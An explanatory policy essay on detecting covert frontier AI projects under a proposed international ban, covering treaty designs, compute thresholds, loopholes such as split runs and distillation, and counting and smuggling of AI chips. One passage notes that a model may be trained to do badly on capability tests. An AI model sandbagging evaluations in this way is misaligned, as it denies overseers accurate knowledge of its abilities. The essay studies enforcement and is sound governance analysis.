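# Detecting and Stopping Secret Frontier AI Development Outside an Authorized Regime

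## What a ban on all outside projects has to achieve

Some proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would let one internationally authorized project build the most capable systems and forbid all others. Supporters argue that rival developers race each other at the expense of safety, and that one careless developer could endanger people everywhere. They mainly fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which its makers might be unable to control. No such ban exists today. Whether one could work depends heavily on covert projects, which are prohibited development efforts hidden from the regime.

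As long as the danger lasts, the ban must keep everyone outside the authorized project from reaching the capabilities reserved for that project. The regime therefore has to deal with companies that secretly break the rules, governments that sign but cheat, and governments that never signed and build openly.

### How the task differs from ordinary treaty compliance

Such a ban is usually measured against the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. Observers generally credit the NPT with holding down the number of nuclear-armed states, although India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. That is a respectable record for a nuclear treaty, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et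 al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets a stricter standard for AI. A "breakout", in which some party builds artificial superintelligence before the others can stop it, "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

Catching every covert project is a very demanding standard. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching any given project, and twenty start during the life of the regime, the chance of catching all twenty is 0.95^20, or about 36%, assuming the cases are independent. Real cases would not be independent, since a hiding method that works once may work again, and catching one project early may deter others. A missed project may also fail on its own for lack of chips, skilled people or time. Still, one missed project may be enough to defeat the ban, and the proposals described below differ on how quickly that could happen.

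A second difficulty is that a treaty ordinarily binds only the states that accept it, but here the states that refuse matter just as much. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years. The MIRI draft therefore denies AI chips to non-members and permits members to act against them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft notes that members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but would have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures by others.

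Private companies build most of the leading AI models, so each member state would also have to police its own firms and convince its rivals that it had done so. Rivals would have good reason to doubt this, because a government that wanted a covert project could deliberately police its firms badly.

The ban also has no agreed end date, like the NPT, which its parties extended indefinitely in 1995. Nobody can say in advance when a ban on ASI could safely end. Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions only when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous, which would require, among other things, strong controls on misuse and a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend). They think this could take decades. Small yearly risks add up over such a period, so a regime with a 1% chance each year of missing a project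 that goes on to succeed has about a 26% chance of failing within thirty years.

The yearly risk is also unlikely to stay constant, because algorithmic progress (better training methods) reduces the computation needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a project that needs 240 chips today would need one chip in five years. They would therefore restrict research as well as hardware, although they call research bans controversial and normally a bad idea.

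### Compute, chips and the supply chain

Today's AI models consist largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which can run to hundreds of billions or more. In training, a computer feeds the model data, measures how far its output falls short of the goal, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats this many times. Developers usually start with a long stage called pre-training, then do shorter rounds of further training, called post-training or fine-tuning. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out work is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the calculation done by chips. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Large totals are written as powers of ten, so 1e25 means a 1 followed by 25 zeros. According to MIRI, GPT-4 was the first model to need more than 1e25 FLOP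 in training, and developers had trained about 30 such models by 2025.

Nearly all of this work runs on AI accelerators, chips that carry out very large numbers of such operations in parallel. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, is the common unit of account, and analysts state mixed stocks of chips as "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same total computing power. Scher and colleagues put its speed at 990 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format, which is close to 1e15. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so they fall well short of that peak. Assuming that they achieve 40% of it, and given about 31.5 million seconds in a year, one H100 yields

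1e15 × 0.4 × 3.15e7 ≈ 1.3e22 FLOP per year.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3e24 FLOP to train. On this conversion, roughly 240 H100s could do that in a year, or 1,000 H100s in three months. A run of 1e25 FLOP would require about 800 H100s for a year.

Scher and colleagues estimate about two and a half times as much output per chip as the conversion above, because they assume 50% utilization in an 8-bit format, in which an H100 works about twice as fast. Under their assumptions, 16 H100s could perform 1e24 FLOP in two years instead of five.

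Regulators focus on compute because it is physical. A trained model can fit on a few storage drives, and a researcher can remember a training method, but thousands of accelerators need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. However, compute is only loosely linked to capability, especially when a model is being used rather than trained. Someone who already has a powerful model can get better results by using more compute to run it (inference scaling), without a large training run. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. In August 2025 they still treated the second problem as less serious, because existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building ASI. They warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer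 capabilities advanced before an agreement.

New accelerators come out of an unusually narrow supply chain. Scher and colleagues describe its main stages as they stood in 2025:

- **Design.** Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips.
- **Fabrication.** TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the processors at the heart of an accelerator. Most AI chips come from a family of its production processes that probably only two or three plants support.
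- **Lithography.** Advanced fabrication depends on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them.
- **Memory.** Accelerators need stacks of high-bandwidth memory placed next to the processor, and two or three companies dominate that market.

Packaging, testing and assembly into servers follow. A coalition that controlled these few points could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data center, and a covert project would struggle to build a replacement supply chain unnoticed. The main exception is China's domestic industry, which already produces some notable AI chips outside the Nvidia and TSMC supply chain. Controlling production also does nothing about chips already sold, so a regime would begin with a stock of unaccounted chips that it has not located or brought under monitoring. Scher and colleagues point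 out that the danger depends on the absolute number of these chips. Their share of the world total may shrink as production grows, but that would not make a covert project any weaker.

### Three designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the purest version of a single authorized project, in which one highly secure facility, cut off from the internet, would be the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that matches humans in all areas. A global moratorium would stop all other training runs above a set amount of compute. Member governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse such runs, and would withhold accelerators, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from non-members. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, would stay legal. Members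 would share the benefits of the consortium's work.

The idea predates AI. In 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work and inspect the rest. The Soviet Union opposed the plan, and it failed. Hausenloy and colleagues do not mention Baruch and look instead to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. Those are weaker parallels because Baruch's plan, like MAGIC, relied on prohibition. CERN has no rival because one would cost too much, and nobody would bomb or blockade a country for building one.

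Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside the political feasibility of their moratorium and the rules needed to enforce it. Their design therefore has the least detail on how to catch hidden rivals, although it has the greatest need to catch them. Cloud companies can refuse to serve a secret project, but that would not stop a government with its own data center. Hausenloy and colleagues also argue that an authorized project could guard its secrets, citing the Manhattan Project, which the American military kept secret from 1942 to 1946 although some 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The same example suggests that a determined state could hide a very large covert project from the public, though not necessarily from foreign spies.

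A monopoly has drawbacks even when no outside project breaks it. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the research organization Forethought, compares an international project with regulated private development. A monopoly could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misaligned systems, but it could also lead to abuse of power and less innovation. The paper tentatively favors an international project.

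The MIRI draft of November 2025 would authorize nobody to build more capable general-purpose systems. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit large training runs everywhere, move all but small clusters of chips into monitored facilities and restrict research that could bring ASI closer. People could keep using existing models. Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and with sabotage or military force as a last resort. A single project could still be allowed later, because the draft includes a globally monitored development effort among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions.

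*AI 2040* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends a third approach, called Plan A, and presents it as a year-by-year scenario. The United States and China strike a deal in 2029, make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040, while dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text of *AI 2040* but speaks only for himself, describes how the deal would work. The two governments jointly control new chips, track down existing ones and place them in data centers that each side may audit. Developers keep training models under a ceiling on capabilities, which both governments raise at the same time.

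Only MAGIC is a monopoly, with one legal builder. The MIRI draft allows none for now, and Plan A allows many who work in the open. These two plans matter here because they contain the most detailed work on covert projects and address the same problem of a rival who hides.

They also change what a hidden rival stands to gain. Under a halt, even a slow covert project eventually passes the legal frontier, but under Plan A the legal developers keep advancing and a small hidden project may never catch up. Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a violator using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems speed up their own improvement. On this estimate, a single missed violator is much less dangerous than in MIRI's view, provided the deal lasts long enough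 for the authorized work to succeed. Alexander doubts that such deals last: New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. MAGIC falls between a halt and Plan A, because its builders would stop whenever they could not show that the next system was safe, and would lose their lead while they waited.

### From definition to enforcement

Under any of these designs, enforcement involves five tasks. The regime must first define what it prohibits in terms an inspector can check. It must count the world's chips, since without a total nobody can tell how many are missing. It must find undeclared sites where missing chips may be in use, and watch the people and methods that could make a small number of chips enough for a prohibited project. It must judge what it has found, because a secret military data center may have nothing to do with AI, and a false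 accusation could lead to an attack on an innocent country. Finally, it must coerce the violator into stopping, through sanctions, sabotage or force, before the project reaches its goal.

An error in one task carries over into the next. A vague definition produces disputed findings, and a poor count leaves investigators unsure whether there is anything to look for. Scher and colleagues recognize that this uncertainty could itself bring down the regime, because leaders who suspect a covert project but cannot find it may decide it is safer to abandon the agreement and build ASI themselves.

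## Where to draw the line between permitted and prohibited work

A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late, because nobody could safely wait to see whether a system qualified. The line has to come at some earlier step that inspectors can measure. The MIRI draft and the European Union's AI Act both draw it mainly by the amount of compute used in training.

### Why rules count training compute

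Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit the compute used to train them instead, because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A developer knows roughly how much compute it has allocated to a run, and an auditor can check the figure afterwards.

Compute is easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, because it is physical and depends on a few suppliers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also points out that compute is quantifiable and that governments can deny it to particular users.

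However, compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research organization Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, explains why. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99% of training compute, and increasing it consistently produced stronger models. Developers have since found other ways to spend compute, some of which add more capability per FLOP or are not counted at all.

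### The thresholds in the MIRI draft and the AI Act

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 1e24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 1e23 FLOP, and it requires advance approval for any other training above 1e22 FLOP. The AI Act adds duties as models get larger but bans nothing on the basis of compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | MIRI draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1e22 | Free | Usually no duties for general-purpose models |
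| 1e22 to 1e23 | Report and advance approval | Usually no duties for general-purpose models |
| 1e23 to 1e24 | New models need approval; further training of existing models is banned | Documentation and copyright duties |
| 1e24 to 1e25 | Banned | Documentation and copyright duties |
| Above 1e25 | Banned | Presumption of "systemic risk", with safety and security duties |

The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters. This includes fine-tuning, as well as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a reward, but not prompting, which leaves the parameters unchanged. The draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in a 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so that developers can't lower their compute totals by using less precise numbers.

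For a run between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP, the developer must hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The developer may use only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the coalition's technical body keeps, so a new method is forbidden at this scale until that body approves it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the MIRI text, is more lenient because it treats 30 days without a reply as approval unless the agency asks for more time. An overworked agency could then let through runs it had never examined.

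Scher and colleagues set the 1e24 limit slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, to leave a margin for better algorithms. By their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They compare this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits forced navies to scrap existing warships. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

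The European thresholds are meant to regulate a market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that uses more than 1e25 FLOP to train a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, then assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. *EU Commission* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, adds that notification may be due before training ends. The developer can argue that its model is weaker than expected for that amount of compute, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a strong model below the threshold.

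### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters for anyone to download and cannot take them back. Someone who wants a more capable model can train these parameters further, on worked examples or with reinforcement learning, without paying for the most expensive stage of training, which the original developer has already completed.

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3 and released in January 2025, is one example of how further training can improve a model. Epoch AI reports that the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model, or roughly 6e23 FLOP if pre-training took 3e24.

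OpenAI's o1 apparently improved a lot with even less extra training compute. Epoch AI estimates that this training took under 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. That comparison is less certain, because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was based on GPT-4o. The o1 model also uses more compute per answer, so training does not explain the whole gain. Both results came from leading developers working on their own models, and a small outside group might do worse.

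The MIRI draft would prohibit a repeat of the R1-Zero run, which used about six times the compute the draft allows for post-training. The draft also counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so a developer could not resume pre-training an old model under the higher limit of 1e24.

The European rule would probably also miss the R1-Zero run, which used a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as responsible for a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. The answer could change if the company could not know or estimate the original figure. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives the fallback threshold as a third of 1e25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third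 of 1e23 FLOP for others. If DeepSeek-V3 fell in the lower class, the threshold would be about 3.3e22 FLOP, and the R1-Zero run would be far above it.

A proportional limit is a poor fit for a ban because it gives the largest allowance to whoever starts from the largest model. MIRI's fixed limit avoids this, but inspectors could have trouble enforcing it. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster could perform 1e22 FLOP in about a week. At that speed it would reach 1e23 FLOP in about ten weeks, or in about six months on the more cautious conversion used earlier. A banned pre-training run would be very slow on an exempt cluster, but a banned fine-tuning run could finish within a year. It is unclear how much capability a developer could add with 1e23 FLOP, since R1-Zero's gains took several times more compute.

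### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the original form, the student learns to match the scores the teacher assigns to each possible next word. A developer without access to those scores can instead train the student on the teacher's written answers.

DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. It was a small language model from 2019, and its ratio may not hold for current systems. Distillation has since become common among leading developers. Meta used it in 2025 to train the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Generating training text can also take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget, which Epoch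 AI considers unusually high.

Distillation's effect on the gap between rivals is harder to measure. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Distillation accounts for at most this difference of about seven months, which also includes the effects of published research, stolen secrets, shared datasets and methods that American companies have already shown to work. A covert project could also use several of these channels, but it would need a stronger model to learn from, so a halt on new models would eventually leave it with nothing better to copy.

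When a developer distills a large "teacher" model into a smaller "student", most compute rules count only the student's training. Suppose the teacher took 4e24 FLOP to train and the student needed 3% of that, as DistilBERT did. The student's run would use 1.2e23 FLOP, about an eighth of MIRI's limit for a new model. The run would still need approval, and inspectors who saw the training data could recognize another model's outputs in it. They could then refuse the run, or the technical body could leave distillation off the whitelist. Neither measure would help against a developer who never reported the run.

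The AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but that is usually much less than the compute used to train the teacher model. Adding the teacher's full training compute would push the student in this example over 4e24 and make it illegal. A strict version of that rule would go too far, because much ordinary text on the internet now comes from AI models, and almost any new model would have some of their training compute added to its total. A workable rule would apply only above a minimum share of machine-written data, which would give developers a reason to stay just below that share.

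### Inference scaling

Inference scaling needs no further training. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts at a problem, from which a program picks the best. *Beyond Compute*, a 2025 paper on alternatives to compute thresholds, describes systems that make hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem. Software around the model can also let it search the web, run code or consult a database.

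All this takes very little compute compared with training. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes two FLOP per active parameter for each token, which is a word or part of one. A model with 40 billion active parameters would therefore use 8e10 FLOP per token, or 8e14 FLOP for a 10,000-token answer. A thousand such answers would take 8e17 FLOP, less than a millionth of a 1e24 FLOP training run. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could generate all thousand in about half an hour.

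Epoch AI shows that o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, performs significantly better with tools than without them, with the same training compute. It also cites Claude Code, a product that gives Anthropic's model tools for working on software. It is difficult to say how much capability such methods could add. Letting a model make extra attempts at a problem helps most when a computer can check the answers, as with a mathematical proof or a working program, and less when nobody can tell which attempt is right.

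No training threshold applies, because the parameters never change. Under the MIRI draft, only chip monitoring could restrict such use, and the draft leaves small clusters unmonitored. The Commission could designate a model based on its capabilities, but that would put duties on its provider without stopping anyone from running a copy.

The boundary also blurs when someone saves a model's best answers and trains on them. The training counts toward the threshold, but the much larger effort of producing and sorting the answers may not. If it doesn't, a covert project could shift most of its work into that stage.

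### Ten runs that add up

Developers can also stay below a threshold by dividing the work. Suppose the cap is 1e24 FLOP and a developer performs ten runs of 9e23, each starting from the previous run's final parameters. With 1,000 H100s, each run would take about 25 days, and the whole series would take a little over eight months.

An inspector who judges each run separately would find ten legal runs, each 10% below the cap. An inspector who adds them up would use a simple rule:

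total for the new model = total for the model it started from + compute of the new run.

The total is 9e23 after one run and 1.8e24 after two, so the second run breaks the cap. After ten runs the total is 9e24, nine times the cap.

The MIRI draft would stop this series at the second run, because it applies a lower limit of 1e23 to everything after pre-training. The developer could respond with one run of 9e23 followed by 81 runs of 1e23, which also adds up to 9e24 without any run exceeding its limit. The draft's article on training sets no explicit total for such a chain. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse, but they would have to rely on their own judgment to do so.

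The AI Act does count cumulatively, although its threshold is ten times higher. Ten runs would leave the model just under 1e25 FLOP, and the twelfth would take it over the threshold. If a different company performed each run, the one-third rule would apply to each modification. Relative to the compute already used, the second run adds 100%, the third 50%, the fourth exactly a third and the fifth a quarter, so no company would exceed the one-third limit from the fourth run onward.

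Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3e24 FLOP, so a cumulative cap of 1e24 would outlaw even a hobbyist's small adjustment to it. A regime could instead start the count for old models on the day the agreement took effect and cap all later training at, say, 1e23. It would also need to know which earlier model, if any, each new one was built from, and a cheater could claim to have started from scratch. Saved copies from different stages of training, which the MIRI draft lets inspectors request, would help them test such a claim. A student model inherits no parameters from its teacher, so a cumulative count would miss distillation unless the regime added a separate rule.

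### Rules based on measured capability

A capability rule applies to a model based on what it can do, however the developer built it. It could cover a fine-tuned, distilled or unusually efficient model that a compute threshold would miss, and it would exempt a large but harmless one. Examples are the Commission's power to designate models and the MIRI provision that lets inspectors pause an approved run when they see worrying capabilities.

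The main drawback of testing is that it can't start until there is a model to test. For a ban on systems that might escape control, a result that arrives after training may be too late. Testers can also underestimate a model if they give it too little compute or the wrong tools, or if the developer has trained it to do badly on the test. They can overestimate a model if it was trained on similar questions and scores better than it performs in real work.

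Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* in November 2026 that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its pre-trained models over time and suggested using it to pace AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. Developers could track it during training, giving regulators a continuous reading before the model is complete, but a figure taken at the end of pre-training would not include gains from later reasoning training or inference scaling. A more important problem for a ban is that a covert project would not submit its models for any test, so capability rules work best on developers who are already cooperating.

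### Rules based on purpose

A third kind of rule would allow large computations for harmless purposes and restrict those that make AI more capable. The MIRI draft does this in a limited way by letting the technical body exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 1e24 FLOP. It also presumes that any unauthorized development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an accuser does not have to prove the developer's intent. Separate bans on research would cover dangerous work that uses little compute.

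*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) describes a more detailed method for slowing the leading companies. Each company would log every job on its chips, with the user, chip type and hours used, and people and AI systems would classify the jobs. "Capabilities" work would include anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. Examples are experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models and running existing models to help with any of these. Serving customers, running misuse detectors and safety research with little effect on capabilities would count as other work. An independent auditor would check the results, which the company might publish every two weeks.

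In Larsen and Dean's illustrative accounts, the change cuts the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They do not think that would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

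They admit that they cannot precisely define capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, published the same week, propose criteria for a good definition. Restricting the listed activities should substantially slow AI progress, even when companies relabel their work to avoid the rule, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given job. When in doubt, Westover and Sheffield would rather restrict a harmless activity than exempt one that speeds up progress. They largely ignore work that needs little compute, which makes sense for slowing large companies but is risky for a ban on small hidden projects.

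On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen claim that additional audits could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to slow an industry. But if the figure means 6% of a company's compute, a company with 100,000 H100s could misreport 6,000 of them. Those chips could perform nearly 8e25 FLOP in a year, enough for 78 runs at the MIRI limit.

Undeclared chips are a larger problem. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a developer can evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. Auditors can't classify that work as permitted or prohibited, because a covert project keeps no honest log of it.

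Westover and Sheffield reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, because it would leave no room for safety research or public access. The MIRI draft's hardware rule is nearly as simple. It prohibits having more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster outside a declared facility, regardless of how the chips are used. A film studio with an undeclared cluster of 17 H100s would violate the rule, as would a covert AI project with the same cluster, but an inspector could establish the violation by counting chips.

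## Counting the world's AI chips

Inspectors can easily check a limit of 16 H100s in a building they have already entered. To learn whether they have missed other buildings, they need a world total to compare with what they have found:

unaccounted chips = chips produced − chips worn out or destroyed − chips located.

The result is a small difference between large numbers, so an error of a few percent in the total can exceed the whole remainder.

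### Estimating production

The count starts at the factories. Suppose chip plants process 10,000 silicon wafers a month for accelerators and get 50 working processors from each, or 6 million processors a year. An H100 also needs five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so if memory makers delivered 25 million stacks that year, assemblers could have finished only 5 million accelerators. Inspectors would then look for a million spare processors in storage. If they found finished accelerators instead, someone must have made memory without reporting it.

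IFP, an American think tank, points out that Nvidia's Hopper chips (including the H100 and H200) compete with its newer Blackwell chips for much of the same memory, processor and packaging capacity. A factory's total capacity therefore limits how many chips of all types it could have made.

Outsiders cannot see these factory figures, so they work from financial reports and analysts' estimates. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that, on that basis, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which together needed over 10 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's later *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide at the end of 2025.

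Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At those rates, manufacturers would have sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to just over 40 million. These figures are extrapolated from growth rates rather than based on a count of chips.

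Epoch AI's figures cover chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei from 2022 onward. They leave out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, which those companies make in much smaller numbers. The unit, the H100-equivalent, is imprecise because it compares chips only by their peak speed in an 8-bit number format. Memory and software also affect what a chip can do in practice, so a regime would have to register individual chips by type and use H100-equivalents only to add them up.

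In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a catch-all category of other owners. The mistake had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5%. If the true total were 20 million chips and inspectors had located 19.7 million, 300,000 would be unaccounted for. With an error of a million in the total, the inspectors could not tell whether the number unaccounted for was zero or 1.3 million. To know that number to within 100,000, they would need a total accurate to half a percent, which only the manufacturers' production records could provide.

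### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By auditing these five, a regime could account for some 14 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. Outside estimates are imprecise even for these companies. Most of Google's stock is specialized chips called TPUs, which Epoch AI puts at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 3.1 to 4.5 million. For other companies, Epoch AI has to infer shares from capital spending and analysts' reports.

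A chip's owner may keep it in another country and rent it to someone else. American export rules restrict where chips go, but a Chinese company can legally rent them in another country. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) quotes an investor describing Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". A useful register would therefore record each chip's location, owner and tenant.

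Estimates of China's AI compute show how uncertain such counts are without inspectors. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity abroad, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion ChinaTalk analysis gets almost the same number from the work that Chinese AI systems perform. It estimates that this work needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumes that only 20% of the national fleet is running at any moment. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. The two methods may therefore agree partly by luck, and ChinaTalk claims to be right only within an order of magnitude.

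### Chips already lost to the records

Chip smuggling to China is the best available test of how well anyone can track chips after sale, because the United States has been trying to stop it since 2022. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 (CNAS, 2025). This widely cited figure is the median from a model that extrapolates from known cases, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

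Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and measures computing power instead of individual chips. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence for nearly 300,000 of the 660,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

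The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure. It believes more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this into 1.5 million Blackwell B200s or 2.1 million H200s by dividing by the rated power of each chip. The true count would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts also includes power for the rest of each server. SemiAnalysis has not published a chip count.

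*Covert Compute*, a September 2026 report by the American nonprofit C4ADS, shows how little of this trade appears in public documents. According to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*, C4ADS found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China. It also found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought in the seven months to January 2026. At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth over $16 billion, about a thousand times what C4ADS documented in these two categories.

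C4ADS also examined Megaspeed International, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia from 2023 to 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* treats the $4.6 billion attributed to Megaspeed as chips that went to China. But C4ADS could not establish who ultimately owns the company, and unclear ownership does not show where the hardware is.

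Comparing two countries' customs records can reveal large flows that neither country reports in full. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it can't be used to identify individual chips.

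Prosecutions provide more detail but cover fewer chips. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that they exported or tried to export with false shipping papers. At $30,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro. The prosecutors allege that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of 2025. The defendants have not been convicted. In a separate case, Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of arranging to export 130 Blackwell B300 servers, 74 of which reached China.

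These chips are missing from American records, but an international regime might still find many of them. Some are probably running in the ordinary data centers of large Chinese companies, and a Chinese government that joined in good faith could order the owners to declare them. If that government meant to cheat, these would be the obvious chips to hold back, because no foreign supplier could trace them to it.

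### Inspecting chips and recording their failure

After owners declare their chips, someone has to verify the declarations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) presents physical inspection as the method that governments could use immediately. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. The main obstacle is political, since governments would have to let foreigners into sensitive buildings.

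Serial numbers alone do not give a reliable count. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives cites an investigation by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers who expected an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. The Supermicro indictment likewise describes replica servers that the defendants allegedly used to fool auditors. Inspectors would need to switch on a sample of machines and check the processors' identities electronically, and unannounced visits would work better.

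Chip failures also complicate the count, and there is no good public estimate of how long accelerators last under heavy use. If 5% failed each year, a stock of 20 million would lose a million chips annually, several times more than the number of unaccounted-for chips the regime was looking for. An owner could build up a hidden stock by reporting a few working chips as failed, so inspectors would have to collect and destroy every failed processor instead of accepting a written report.

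Chip failures would also gradually reduce a hider's stock. If 5% of the chips failed each year, a hidden stock of 300,000 would shrink to about 180,000 in ten years, and at 10% to about 105,000. But algorithmic progress could offset that decline many times over.

### New chips and location checks

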